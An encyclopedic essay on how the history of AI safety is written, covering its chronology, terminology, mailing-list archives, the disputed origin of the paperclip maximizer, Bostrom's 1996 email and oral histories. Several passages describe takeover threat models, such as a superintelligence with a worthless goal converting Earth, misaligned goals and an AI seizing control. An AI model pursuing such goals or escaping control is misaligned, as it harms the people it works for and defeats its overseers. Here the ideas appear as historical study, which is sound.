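# How the history of AI safety is written, and the disputes over its origins

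## The agreed chronology and the questions historians dispute

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). One part, AI alignment, concerns how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Hardly anyone did this work for a living in 2000. By 2025, the field had conferences, government institutes, and teams inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that train the most capable models. Most people who have written its history took part in the field, opposed it, reported on it or went to court over it. They agree on nearly all the dates but much less on the significance of the events.

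### The chronology

The worry is older than the field. In 1951 Alan Turing, a British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, told radio listeners that a machine able to think might think better than people do. In another talk that year, he said people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in the journal *Science* that machines which learn can outpace their makers' understanding, so people may not know until too late when to turn them off (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine better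 than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the machines it designed would be better still.

Organisations came later. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning, where many of MIRI's recruits first learned of the institute. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and game designer, founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand, and Mustafa Suleyman. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across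 most intellectual tasks. Google bought the company in 2014.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year and brought the argument to a general audience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, made the case to his colleagues. In early 2015 many AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million for research. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists both events in its table of dates. In December 2015 Musk founded OpenAI, at first a nonprofit, with a group that included Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, formerly technology chief of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher on neural networks. Dario Amodei,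 who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The public took notice in 2023, when researchers and chief executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction and Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

Even this agreed chronology is sometimes reported with small errors, though nobody's argument depends on them. LessWrong's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a short biography, dates the institute's founding to 2001, while Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that draws on archived web pages and tax filings, gives 27 July 2000. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) puts the institute's change of name in 2012, but it was announced on 30 January 2013.

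Many histories of AI safety begin with the institute, which originally set out to build a superhuman AI. Its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 give the mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Burden and colleagues write that it later turned from building such a system to the dangers of one, and that "It is not clear exactly when this occurred". The tax forms narrow the timing a little. The word "safe" enters the mission in 2007, and by 2013 the aim is that smarter-than-human intelligence should have "a positive impact", though the mission still includes a clause about building one "as necessary". The forms are good evidence of what the institute told the government, but weaker evidence of what its staff worked on.

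### The names of the field

Yudkowsky first called the subject Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) set out the "design features and cognitive architecture" of a benevolent artificial mind. On this view, the job was to design good goals into an AI, and whoever did it would also be building the AI.

"AI safety" is vaguer, and that may have been part of its appeal. A founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, dates the term's adoption to around 2015 and sees it as an attempt to make concern about extinction respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one participant's reading of other people's motives, and MIRI's 2007 mission had already used the word. Still, the 2015 date is consistent with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and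 colleagues that shaped much of the technical agenda. It dealt with accidents in machine learning, covering harmful side effects, unsafe exploration, and the difficulty of supervising a system whose work is hard to check. The term kept widening, and by 2025 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for some thirty governments, also covered deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks and disinformation. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) documents this expansion.

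As the meaning of "safety" widened, people whose concern was still catastrophe moved to "alignment", though participants disagree about who proposed the word and what they meant by it. The former research director's 2021 doctoral thesis noted that "alignment" had become the more popular term for technical work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The meaning of "alignment" then widened too. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* identifies GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, as the turning point. GPT-3 could do many tasks but did not follow instructions, and alignment techniques made it a usable product. AI researchers at large began to use the word for little more than getting a language model to do what they wanted. Some organisations have since preferred "AI security", and Britain renamed its institute accordingly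 in 2025. The same writer attributes this preference to attacks on "safety" by the Trump administration and by technology interests.

A historian who picks one of these names also picks a starting point. If "safety" is meant in the engineer's sense, the history begins with the people who kept aircraft from breaking up and medicines from poisoning patients. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) take this view in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found largely by searching for AI terms alongside words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and concluded that AI safety naturally extends older safety practice. The continuity they describe is real, but they acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and similar forums, and much of the other history happened there.

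In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compare AI safety with AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased decisions. They write that AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field as a whole to safety engineering and the ethics of technology, and alignment to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. That seems about right, and it shows how much of the disagreement is about what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts any project to reduce harm from AI, and under that definition the history also includes research on bias and privacy.

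### Four disputes

Whichever noun they use, historians still disagree about where the ideas came from. One account traces them to established science, first to Turing, Wiener and Good and then to the academics of this century. The other traces them to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and in particular to the email lists where transhumanists argued in the 1990s. The two worlds were certainly in contact. Timelines records that Yudkowsky posted a plan for creating superhuman AI to three such lists on 1 January 2000, seven months before the institute existed. It remains an open question how much of the later argument came from those lists, and whether having passed through one makes an idea any worse.

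Credit for founding the field usually goes to Yudkowsky, Bostrom or both, and Burden and colleagues devote most of their account of the 2000s to the pair. *Large Language Model Safety*, a 2024 survey, instead names Bostrom and Russell as scholars who began to examine the risks systematically around the turn of the century, but both references for that claim are to Yudkowsky. Part of the difficulty is that founding a field can mean stating its problem early or setting up its first organisation. Wiener has a claim to have done the first but plainly not the second.

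The dispute over the laboratories' motives has larger financial stakes. OpenAI's founders said they wanted AGI to benefit everyone, and Anthropic's founders presented their company as one that would put safety first. Critics answer that talk of danger served the founders' ambition and generated good publicity. When Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, what the founders had promised one another, and whether they meant it, became a legal question. Proof of ambition would not show that the fear was insincere, because a person can fear a technology and also want to be the one who builds it.

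Why the field grew when it did may be the hardest of these questions to settle. Burden and colleagues suggest that publicity for *Superintelligence* may have helped bring in researchers and funding, along with the successes of deep learning, which uses large neural networks and took off in 2012. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh find that publications climbed from 2016 and assume, without testing it, that deep learning is part of the cause. Others point to rich donors. The breakthroughs, the book and Musk's gift all fall between 2012 and 2015, so historians cannot separate their effects by the order of events.

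### Terms for weighing the evidence

A primary source is a document from the time or the testimony of someone who was there. A secondary source is a later account that draws on such material. The difference matters when accounts conflict. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, says Good wrote his 1965 paper for *New Scientist*. The library record at Virginia Tech, where Good taught, places the paper in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*.

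Selective quotation causes more trouble than errors of date or place. Good opens his paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He also calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quotes the opening but stops before the proviso. Burden and colleagues quote the proviso but omit the opening. A Gizmodo article replaces the proviso with an ellipsis. Good therefore appears as an enthusiast in some accounts and as someone giving a warning in others, though his paper contains both the enthusiasm and the warning. Gray also reports that Good had "radically altered his stance" by 1998.

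A participant history is an account by someone who worked in the field or for one of its institutions. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of early arguments about catastrophic AI while he was executive director of the Singularity Institute. Few outsiders would have known where to find them. But he also decided which ones to include, and he left out arguments that concerned only whether AI was possible, including Turing's from 1950.

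A genealogy traces a set of ideas to earlier people, texts and groups. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks from AI to whole societies, gives one that runs from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the playwright Karel Čapek in 1920 to Turing, Wiener and Good. These dates can support a claim of priority, which is only that somebody stated an idea first. A claim of descent also needs evidence that the later writer took something from the earlier one. Such evidence exists for part of the sequence, since Turing and Wiener both mention Butler by name. A historian who claims descent from Wiener to the writers of the 2000s has to show similar evidence for that step.

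Presentism is the habit of judging or selecting the past by today's concerns. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose program for maximum productivity bankrupts the owner by leaving him with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell. This is a story about bad business, though anyone who knows Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips will think they recognise it. The resemblance has some basis, because Wiener also feared catastrophe. Earlier in the same article, he describes a machine that has learned war from war games and sacrifices national survival to win on points. Turing's remarks of 1951 pose a similar problem, since readers still disagree about whether they were a warning, a joke or a satire on intellectuals.

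### Who writes the history

Participants write much of the history of AI safety, and they stand to gain credit, recruits, donors and the prestige of a long pedigree. Burden and colleagues describe a field that matures "from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline", which members of a young discipline would want outsiders to believe. CSER's account of the proposal for the Cambridge centre moves directly to Good and lists his Cambridge training first among his credentials.

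Critics have interests too. Researchers in AI ethics compete with safety researchers for funding and attention. According to Roytburg and Miller, some of them argue that fear of remote catastrophe diverts both from people AI already harms. A history that begins in a fringe group suits that argument. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a field with room for people who doubt the existential risk, and tracing the field to aviation and medicine suits that aim. Roytburg and Miller want the two camps to work together, so their proposal depends on there being two camps. Such interests are a reason to check a claim, whichever side makes it, but they don't show that it is false.

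Journalists want characters and a conflict, and they often depend on the goodwill of the people they interview. Litigants want to win, and their lawyers choose the emails that help their case, although the other side can produce the rest. People who compile timelines and encyclopedia pages probably have the least at stake, but they work from what others left online, and much of what is online about MIRI's early years is MIRI's own announcements.

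## Mailing lists, forums and web archives

The email lists and blogs where MIRI's founders argued with other people are better evidence of what they thought, and when, than MIRI's announcements, which present the institute as it wished to appear. Nearly every message is dated, and most are free to read. But volunteers keep much of this record, some of it is missing, and people have since rewritten other parts.

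### What survives

The oldest collection comes from the Extropians list, which transhumanists started in 1991. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both posted there, as did the economist Robin Hanson and Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first Bitcoin payment. The public archive begins in July 1996. For years its host blocked search engines, so the posts didn't appear on Google. In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been on the list, copied the archive to his own site and offered the copy to Google for indexing. Each message has its own page there, with sender and date. Some messages preserve documents from elsewhere. For instance, *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale* (Hughes, 2003) includes a conference programme that lists Bostrom as a speaker.

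Dai's copy is hard to navigate. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces a website that is easier to use, which its maker programmed with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The site opened with about 130,000 messages, written by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. Visitors can filter messages by author or keyword, follow a thread, and click through from a dead link to an archived copy of the page. Software also converted each message into numbers representing its content, and a map places similar messages close together. Visitors can search the labels on the map's clusters but can't search individual messages by meaning, so a historian looking for every post about an AI with a pointless goal still has to guess which words the writers used. Adrian Tymes, who had posted on the original list, told the maker about its successor, extropy-chat. Adding that list's archive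 brought the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. Tymes put the gap between the two archives at about a year and a half.

SL4, the list that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 for discussing advanced AI and the future, has an archive of 21,302 messages. By 2011 hardly anyone used the list, and LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active. When a member suggested closing SL4, others asked him to keep the archive online so that their links to old messages would still work. One of them had a personal copy, but it went back only to 2002. Dai now hosts a mirror of SL4 too, so public access to the two most important lists depends a good deal on one volunteer.

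Some messages survive in more than one copy, so historians can compare them. Yudkowsky's *Re: What is Extropy? (Draft on web)* (1999) carries the time 2:00:45 in one copy and 3:00:45 in another, but the time zones differ by an hour, so the two agree. This shows that nobody changed the time in copying, though the sender's clock may still have been wrong. An index page for August 2000, titled *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036. When a date matters, historians can also check it against the replies around the message.

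The blogs are better preserved. Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote from 2006, is still online with many of its readers' comments. LessWrong has its own staff, lets readers sort the posts on a topic from oldest to newest, and keeps the revision history of its wiki. The Effective Altruism Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Both LessWrong and the Forum are still growing, and both have independent copies. One copy of the Forum includes *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) and records the minute it was posted. Tabarrok read through the old list and was surprised by how much of today's argument about AI its members had covered by 1996.

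Historians use the Wayback Machine for ordinary web pages. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, has been filling it with copies of websites since 1996. Its software visits a page at irregular intervals and records the time of each copy. If a document is missing from one copy of a page and present in the next, the page's owner put it online between those two dates, but may have written it long before.

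### Who first used the paperclip maximizer?

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and so it turns everything it can reach into paperclips or machinery for making them. It is probably the best-known thought experiment in AI safety. Some writers credit it to Bostrom and others to Yudkowsky, and the archives hold enough evidence to partly settle the question.

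The earliest known public use of the paperclip example is in Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He wrote that the hostile AIs he had in mind would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the example or present it as new. Elsewhere in the thread he gave a more technical example, AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of an intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which Yudkowsky described as superhumanly effective and implacably hostile, though not conscious. His offhand tone could equally mean that he had used the paperclip example before or that he thought of it as he typed.

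Bostrom used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), first as an example of an arbitrary goal that a superintelligence might have and would resist any attempt to change. Later he imagined that "a well-meaning team of programmers make a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and that the resulting AI converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The conference was in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August 2003. The Wayback Machine's copy of Bostrom's homepage from 29 July does not list the paper, but the copy from 5 August does. The first archived copy of the paper itself dates from 6 August. He therefore put it online during the conference or within three days of its end.

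Yudkowsky's paperclips therefore appeared in public almost five months before Bostrom's, but that doesn't establish who wrote about them first. Conference organisers usually ask for papers months in advance, so Bostrom could have written his before or after 11 March. He cites Yudkowsky twice, for an experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and for the idea of friendliness as a top goal, but credits nobody for the paperclips.

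Yudkowsky thinks the paperclip example is his. On Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018 he said that "as far as I know, it's me". He said people had searched the archives of the list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message, probably on the Extropians list or SL4, and nobody seems to have claimed the money. He remembered the message as more specific than the one from March 2003. In it, he said, the makers of an AI lose control of its goals, and the thing that satisfies those goals most efficiently turns out to be tiny molecules shaped like paperclips.

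A LessWrong user later had Claude search both archives. Claude supplied the Wayback Machine dates above, which anyone can check by opening the copies. It also reported finding no paperclips on either list before March 2003, and no discussion of them on SL4 before June 2004. The June 2004 date is wrong. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message sent to SL4 on 15 February, Yudkowsky (2004) defends a "paperclip optimization process" at some length, answering a reply to something he had already written about paperclips. A search that missed this exchange could have missed an earlier one. One difficulty is spelling, since Yudkowsky wrote "paperclips" and the man he was answering wrote "paper clips". The finding that nothing predates March 2003 is still believable, because the bounty gave people a reason to look, but the search is worth repeating by hand.

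People also disagree about what the example was supposed to teach. In December 2018 Yudkowsky said he had meant a complete failure to control a superintelligence's goals. Its goal would look random to people, and the most efficient way to satisfy it would happen to be molecular structures resembling paperclips. AI researchers now call this kind of failure inner misalignment, in which the process that builds the AI instils a different goal from the one people chose. Readers usually take Bostrom's version as a case of outer misalignment, in which people give the AI the wrong goal. On this account the two men used the same object for separate purposes, which would make independent invention more likely.

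The early texts are harder to classify. In March 2003, Yudkowsky didn't say how the AI got its goal. Neither did Bostrom in his first passage, and both made roughly the same point, that great intelligence can serve a worthless goal. In the SL4 message of 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that if you want something besides paperclips, "you should not build a paperclip optimization process". That sounds like an AI whose builders gave it the goal, which is the reading he later called a misunderstanding. The remark was a quip in an argument about something else, so it is weak evidence. But his 2018 account relies on a fifteen-year-old memory and uses a distinction that researchers didn't name until 2019.

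Another message from 2003 comes closer to what Yudkowsky remembers. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed training AIs to value the happiness visible in human faces, voices and body language. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) preserves Yudkowsky's objection of 29 May that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal. This example includes the tiny objects and the loss of control, but not the paperclips. Perhaps he later combined it with the other example in memory, though that is only a guess.

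Borrowing in either direction is also possible. The two men had known each other's arguments for years. In March 1999 Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, was already disputing another member's claim that a superintelligence would not care about its supply of atoms. In September 2003 he was the guest at an online chat for SL4 members. If either mentioned paperclips to the other in conversation, no archive will show it. The archives therefore support the claim that Yudkowsky made the first public use of the example now known to survive, but they can't establish who invented it. The idea behind it is older than both uses, since Muehlhauser, in his timeline, finds a superintelligence with a pointless goal in a paper that Good wrote in 1970.

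### Edits and deletions

LessWrong has changed whom it credits with the paperclip maximizer. An old copy of its *Paperclip maximizer* entry names Bostrom as the first to describe the idea, as does another copy, *Paperclip maximizer* (2022). The revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that an editor, Raymond Arnold, later replaced Bostrom's name with "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom (circa 2003)", and then with Yudkowsky alone, on the Extropians list. Arnold also renamed the idea, so that the AI now makes molecular "squiggles", and added a note on the lesson Yudkowsky says he intended. The last edit to LessWrong's version dates from 5 April 2023, so the credit changed between some point in 2022 and that day, around the time of the bounty.

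The new credit fits the surviving evidence better than the old one did, but the new name fits it worse, since Yudkowsky wrote "paperclips" in 2003. One LessWrong reader complained that the edits had removed the idea's actual form from the record. LessWrong has since added a second entry under the old name, *Paperclip maximizer*, which Yudkowsky helped to write. The old wiki's address now leads to LessWrong's rewritten text, so a 2015 work that cited the old page to show that Bostrom had the idea first now appears to cite a page that says otherwise.

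Most later changes are smaller and have innocent explanations. Yudkowsky's SL4 message of February 2004 ends with a signature that gives MIRI's web address as intelligence.org, which the institute didn't adopt until 2013. Yudkowsky (2003), *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, survives in Hibbard's own files with the original address, singinst.org. Someone regenerated the SL4 archive in July 2013 and presumably replaced the old address throughout to keep the links working. Bostrom's paper also has an updated link, and he labels the online text "slightly revised" from the printed one. Claude found that the copies of the paper from August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 are byte-for-byte identical, so a historian who needs Bostrom's exact words from that summer should quote one of those.

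Yudkowsky and Hanson disclosed their changes when they turned their 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias into a book. The foreword mentions updates and corrections to the text and refers readers to the original posts. The disclosure matters because the debate was about how fast AI would improve, and a small correction could make a forecast look better than it was.

Deleted forum posts are hard to detect. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum both let authors withdraw their posts, and moderators can remove posts too. The best-known case dates from July 2010, when Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post by a user called Roko. It described a future AI that might punish people who had known about it but not helped to build it. Copies circulated anyway, and the deletion made the post far more famous. Most deleted posts attract no such interest, and unless a mirror or the Wayback Machine saved a copy,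 only a dead link remains.

### Private years and missing people

Members of email lists could not withdraw a message after sending it, and some had believed that only subscribers would read what they wrote. When Muehlhauser collected posts from the Extropians list in 2012, he wrote that all posts from before 1998 were private by agreement among the subscribers, and that publishing them would require every subscriber's permission. Dai then noticed that the archive already held posts from 1996 and 1997, and asked why anyone thought they were private.

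Messages from 1996 mostly clear this up. On 25 July Max More, the philosopher who ran the Extropy Institute, introduced a restatement of the group's beliefs, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), by announcing that the list had a new server and that its posts were now being archived. In August he explained in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* (More, 1996) that there was no archive of the first five years, but that members could add their own old posts if they quoted only people who had consented. By October the welcome message in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (McFadzean, 1996) warned new subscribers that anything they wrote would appear in public. The private period therefore seems to have run from 1991 to July 1996, which would make Muehlhauser's cut-off about a year and a half too late.

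Some of the early posts survive. Finney (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, mentions that he had joined in August 1991, had been rereading some very old posts and might repost a few. Other members may also have kept copies. More's condition would be an obstacle for a member who wanted to publish such a collection today, because people on email lists quote one another in their replies, so hardly any thread has only one author. Some of those authors, including Finney, have died. Outsiders therefore know least about the years in which transhumanists first discussed many of these subjects online, which limits any account of transhumanism as an ancestor of AI safety.

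The public years have their own biases. McFadzean told newcomers in a welcome message that the list was no place for "debating the basics", and that anyone who argued for dying naturally at sixty could expect to be refuted and finally ignored. People who disagreed about the basics had little reason to stay, so the archive shows more agreement than a wider group would have had. It also leaves out people who didn't know English or had no internet access. Decades later, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who was reading about the list regretted having been the right age for it but having no regular internet access until 2004.

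Even a prolific writer's contributions are easy to undercount. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* follows Dai from a cryptography list in 1994 through the Extropians list and SL4 to LessWrong. For email lists, it mostly includes only threads he started, and its compilers warn that this will miss some substantive replies. The same rule applied to Yudkowsky would miss his SL4 message on the paperclip optimizer, which was a reply. Engineers who worried about the same problems inside a company or university department but never posted do not appear in the archives at all.

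### Bostrom's 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email that he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, while he was a student in London, in a thread about offensive styles of communication. According to *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, he had praised an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking. His example was a sentence stating that Black people are more stupid than white people, which he said he liked and thought true. He added that he did not dislike Black people and thought it probable that their average IQ was lower. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and used a racial slur to illustrate this.

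Bostrom wrote in *Apology for an Old Email* that he was publishing it because he had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting, said that it did not represent his views "then or now", and added that he had apologised on the list within 24 hours. He attributed some differences in cognitive capacity to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care. He took no position on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, saying that it was not his area of expertise. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but favoured wide parental choice over genetic screening.

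Many readers found the apology inadequate. Black students at Oxford told Cherwell they felt disgusted and afraid, and one thought the philosophy department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. The philosophy faculty rejected the views and the language, and the university opened an investigation. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the email to his later work. Bostrom had written about "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that a population's abilities decline because its less able members have more children. Critics had already called that concern eugenicist.

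Effective altruists were divided. In the comments on *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, one person found the apology defensive, and another asked whether it was Bostrom's job to lie about evidence that the commenter considered ambiguous. So many posts arrived that the Forum's moderators opened a single page for them, *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology*, and hid other posts on the subject from the front page for anyone who had not chosen to see them. A historian relying on archived copies of the front page would therefore underestimate the reaction.

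Oxford's investigation ended in August 2023. The university told Bostrom that it did not consider him to be a racist or to hold racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. These findings are public because Bostrom added an extract from the university's letter to his apology. The extract omits text from the middle, so the full letter might be more or less favorable to him.

If the email came from the public archive, as Bostrom's explanation implies, he sent it after July 1996, by which time More had told subscribers that their posts were going into one. That makes it hard to call the email private, though few people in 1996 expected strangers to search their messages 25 years later. Bostrom wrote that it would probably have been best for all the list's messages to be "buried and forgotten", since people had developed the good ideas elsewhere and the rest deserved oblivion.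 But later versions of an idea can't show who had it first or who was in the conversation, and the posts that can show this are in the same archive as the email.

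## Interviews, podcasts and oral histories

Some of the conversations that shaped AI safety happened in person and left no emails to archive, so their history depends on interviews. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major backer. About two years later Hassabis had lunch with Musk at SpaceX and told him that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports both meetings. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, quotes Hassabis on the visit. It adds that Musk sat silent for almost a minute and soon put $5 million into DeepMind as a way to monitor it, a motive that a bank record of the investment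 would not show.

Interviews can recover a motive like this one or a decision that nobody wrote down, but they depend on memory and on why the two people were talking.

### What kinds of interview exist

Archivists use "oral history" for something more planned than a recorded conversation. In *Doing Oral History Is Slow Work. Can Artificial Intelligence Help?*, Orozco-Espinel (2024) describes how the historian sets the project's goals, chooses the narrators and gets to know them, records the interviews, and then transcribes and indexes them for an archive. A careful project also gets written consent. In 2024 a project on the history of AI at Edinburgh interviewed seven people, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns of their dangers. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories* page, interviewees completed a consent form beforehand and corrected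 the transcript before publication. Correction removes mishearings, but it also lets speakers take back unguarded remarks. The project published the audio for six of the seven, so historians can check those transcripts against the recordings.

Nobody seems to have compiled an oral history of AI safety. The Computer History Museum in California has recorded hundreds of oral histories with computing pioneers, but it does not appear to have a collection on AI safety. Carnegie Mellon University has video and transcripts of 22 AI scholars, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who convened an early meeting of AI researchers on long-term risks in 2009. But the scholars mostly talked about the future, and Illah Nourbakhsh, who made the archive with Jennifer Keating, says it is "not a history project".

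AI safety has many podcasts, but their hosts pick guests whom an audience will want to hear and seldom plan for the needs of historians. In some episodes, the guest is also promoting a company or a book.

Researchers have also conducted a few sets of anonymised interviews, asking many people similar questions. In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, and later published most of the transcripts. Anonymity helps people speak freely, but it stops historians from checking whether a speaker was in a position to know. Ethnographers, who study communities from within, combine interviews with their own observations.

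### The podcasts and *The Scaling Era*

AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is probably the best podcast for the history of technical ideas. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, started it in 2020. He takes guests through their papers at length and publishes full transcripts. The 80,000 Hours Podcast, which began in 2017, covers more of the surrounding movement. Its publisher is a nonprofit that gives career advice and has long encouraged people to work on risks from AI. Hosts who share a guest's assumptions can ask much better technical questions than a general reporter, but they are less likely to ask whether the work was worth doing.

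The date of a recording matters as much as the date of an email. A recording from 2021 is good evidence of what a researcher believed in 2021, but anything the researcher says in it about the Singularity Institute in 2008 is a thirteen-year-old memory.

*The Scaling Era* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech, is subtitled "An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025". By the archivists' definition, it is an anthology of excerpts from Patel's podcast interviews with people such as Amodei, Hassabis, Sutskever and Yudkowsky, arranged by theme. The guests spoke before anyone knew how things would turn out, so the book records what the heads of the labs expected at the time. It is weaker evidence of why they expected it, because several guests ran companies that needed investors to believe larger models would keep getting better, and even a sincere forecast could help persuade them. The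 arrangement by theme also separates answers from the conversation around them, so a historian who wants to quote one should go back to the full episode.

### Seventeen interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is closer to social research. Between March 2023 and February 2024, it asked 17 specialists how human-level AI would arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe, what to do about it and what mistakes the field had made. The interviews were semi-structured, so the conversation could depart from the standard list of questions, and the list itself changed as the interviews went on.

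The author found more dissent than expected. Seven people accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble current language models, while four leaned towards something quite different. The author didn't raise every subject with everyone, so "seven" means that at least seven people held the view and thought it worth mentioning.

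The answers about mistakes are the most useful to a historian. Some respondents said the field had supported the leading AI companies and so helped to start a race between them. Others complained that it was insular, relied too much on theory or had ignored policy for too long. The respondents reached no consensus, but their answers show that people inside the field were making some of its critics' arguments by early 2024.

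The sample's one serious gap is that nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so MIRI's side is largely missing even though many respondents criticised the institute. The author chose people partly for their seniority and partly because they were easy to reach, and all of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. One of them, Adam Gleave, runs FAR AI, the nonprofit that hosts the study on its website, and commented on early drafts.

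### The Extropians meet again

In January 2026 four former members of the Extropians list met online to debate AI: More, Yudkowsky, the designer Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who had worked for years at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that he might have originated the paperclip maximizer, a weaker claim than Yudkowsky had made in 2018.

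The conversation is better evidence about what became of the list's ideas. More argued that not using AGI is dangerous too, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI could help. Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die, and he now considers Friendly AI a failed project. Vita-More told the others, "We've known each other for decades," and "We're not aligned." Anyone who traces AI safety back to the Extropians therefore has to explain why people from the same list reached opposite conclusions. Mindplex's reviewer, who openly sides with the transhumanists, felt that they were discussing the same issues as in the late 1990s, though a reunion tends to emphasise what has stayed the same.

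### What Larry Page said to Elon Musk

Elon Musk says that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species, for wanting to protect people from AI. Page was a close friend, and Musk often stayed at his house. Musk repeated his account of the insult under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Eva Roytburg (2026) reported the testimony for Fortune in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

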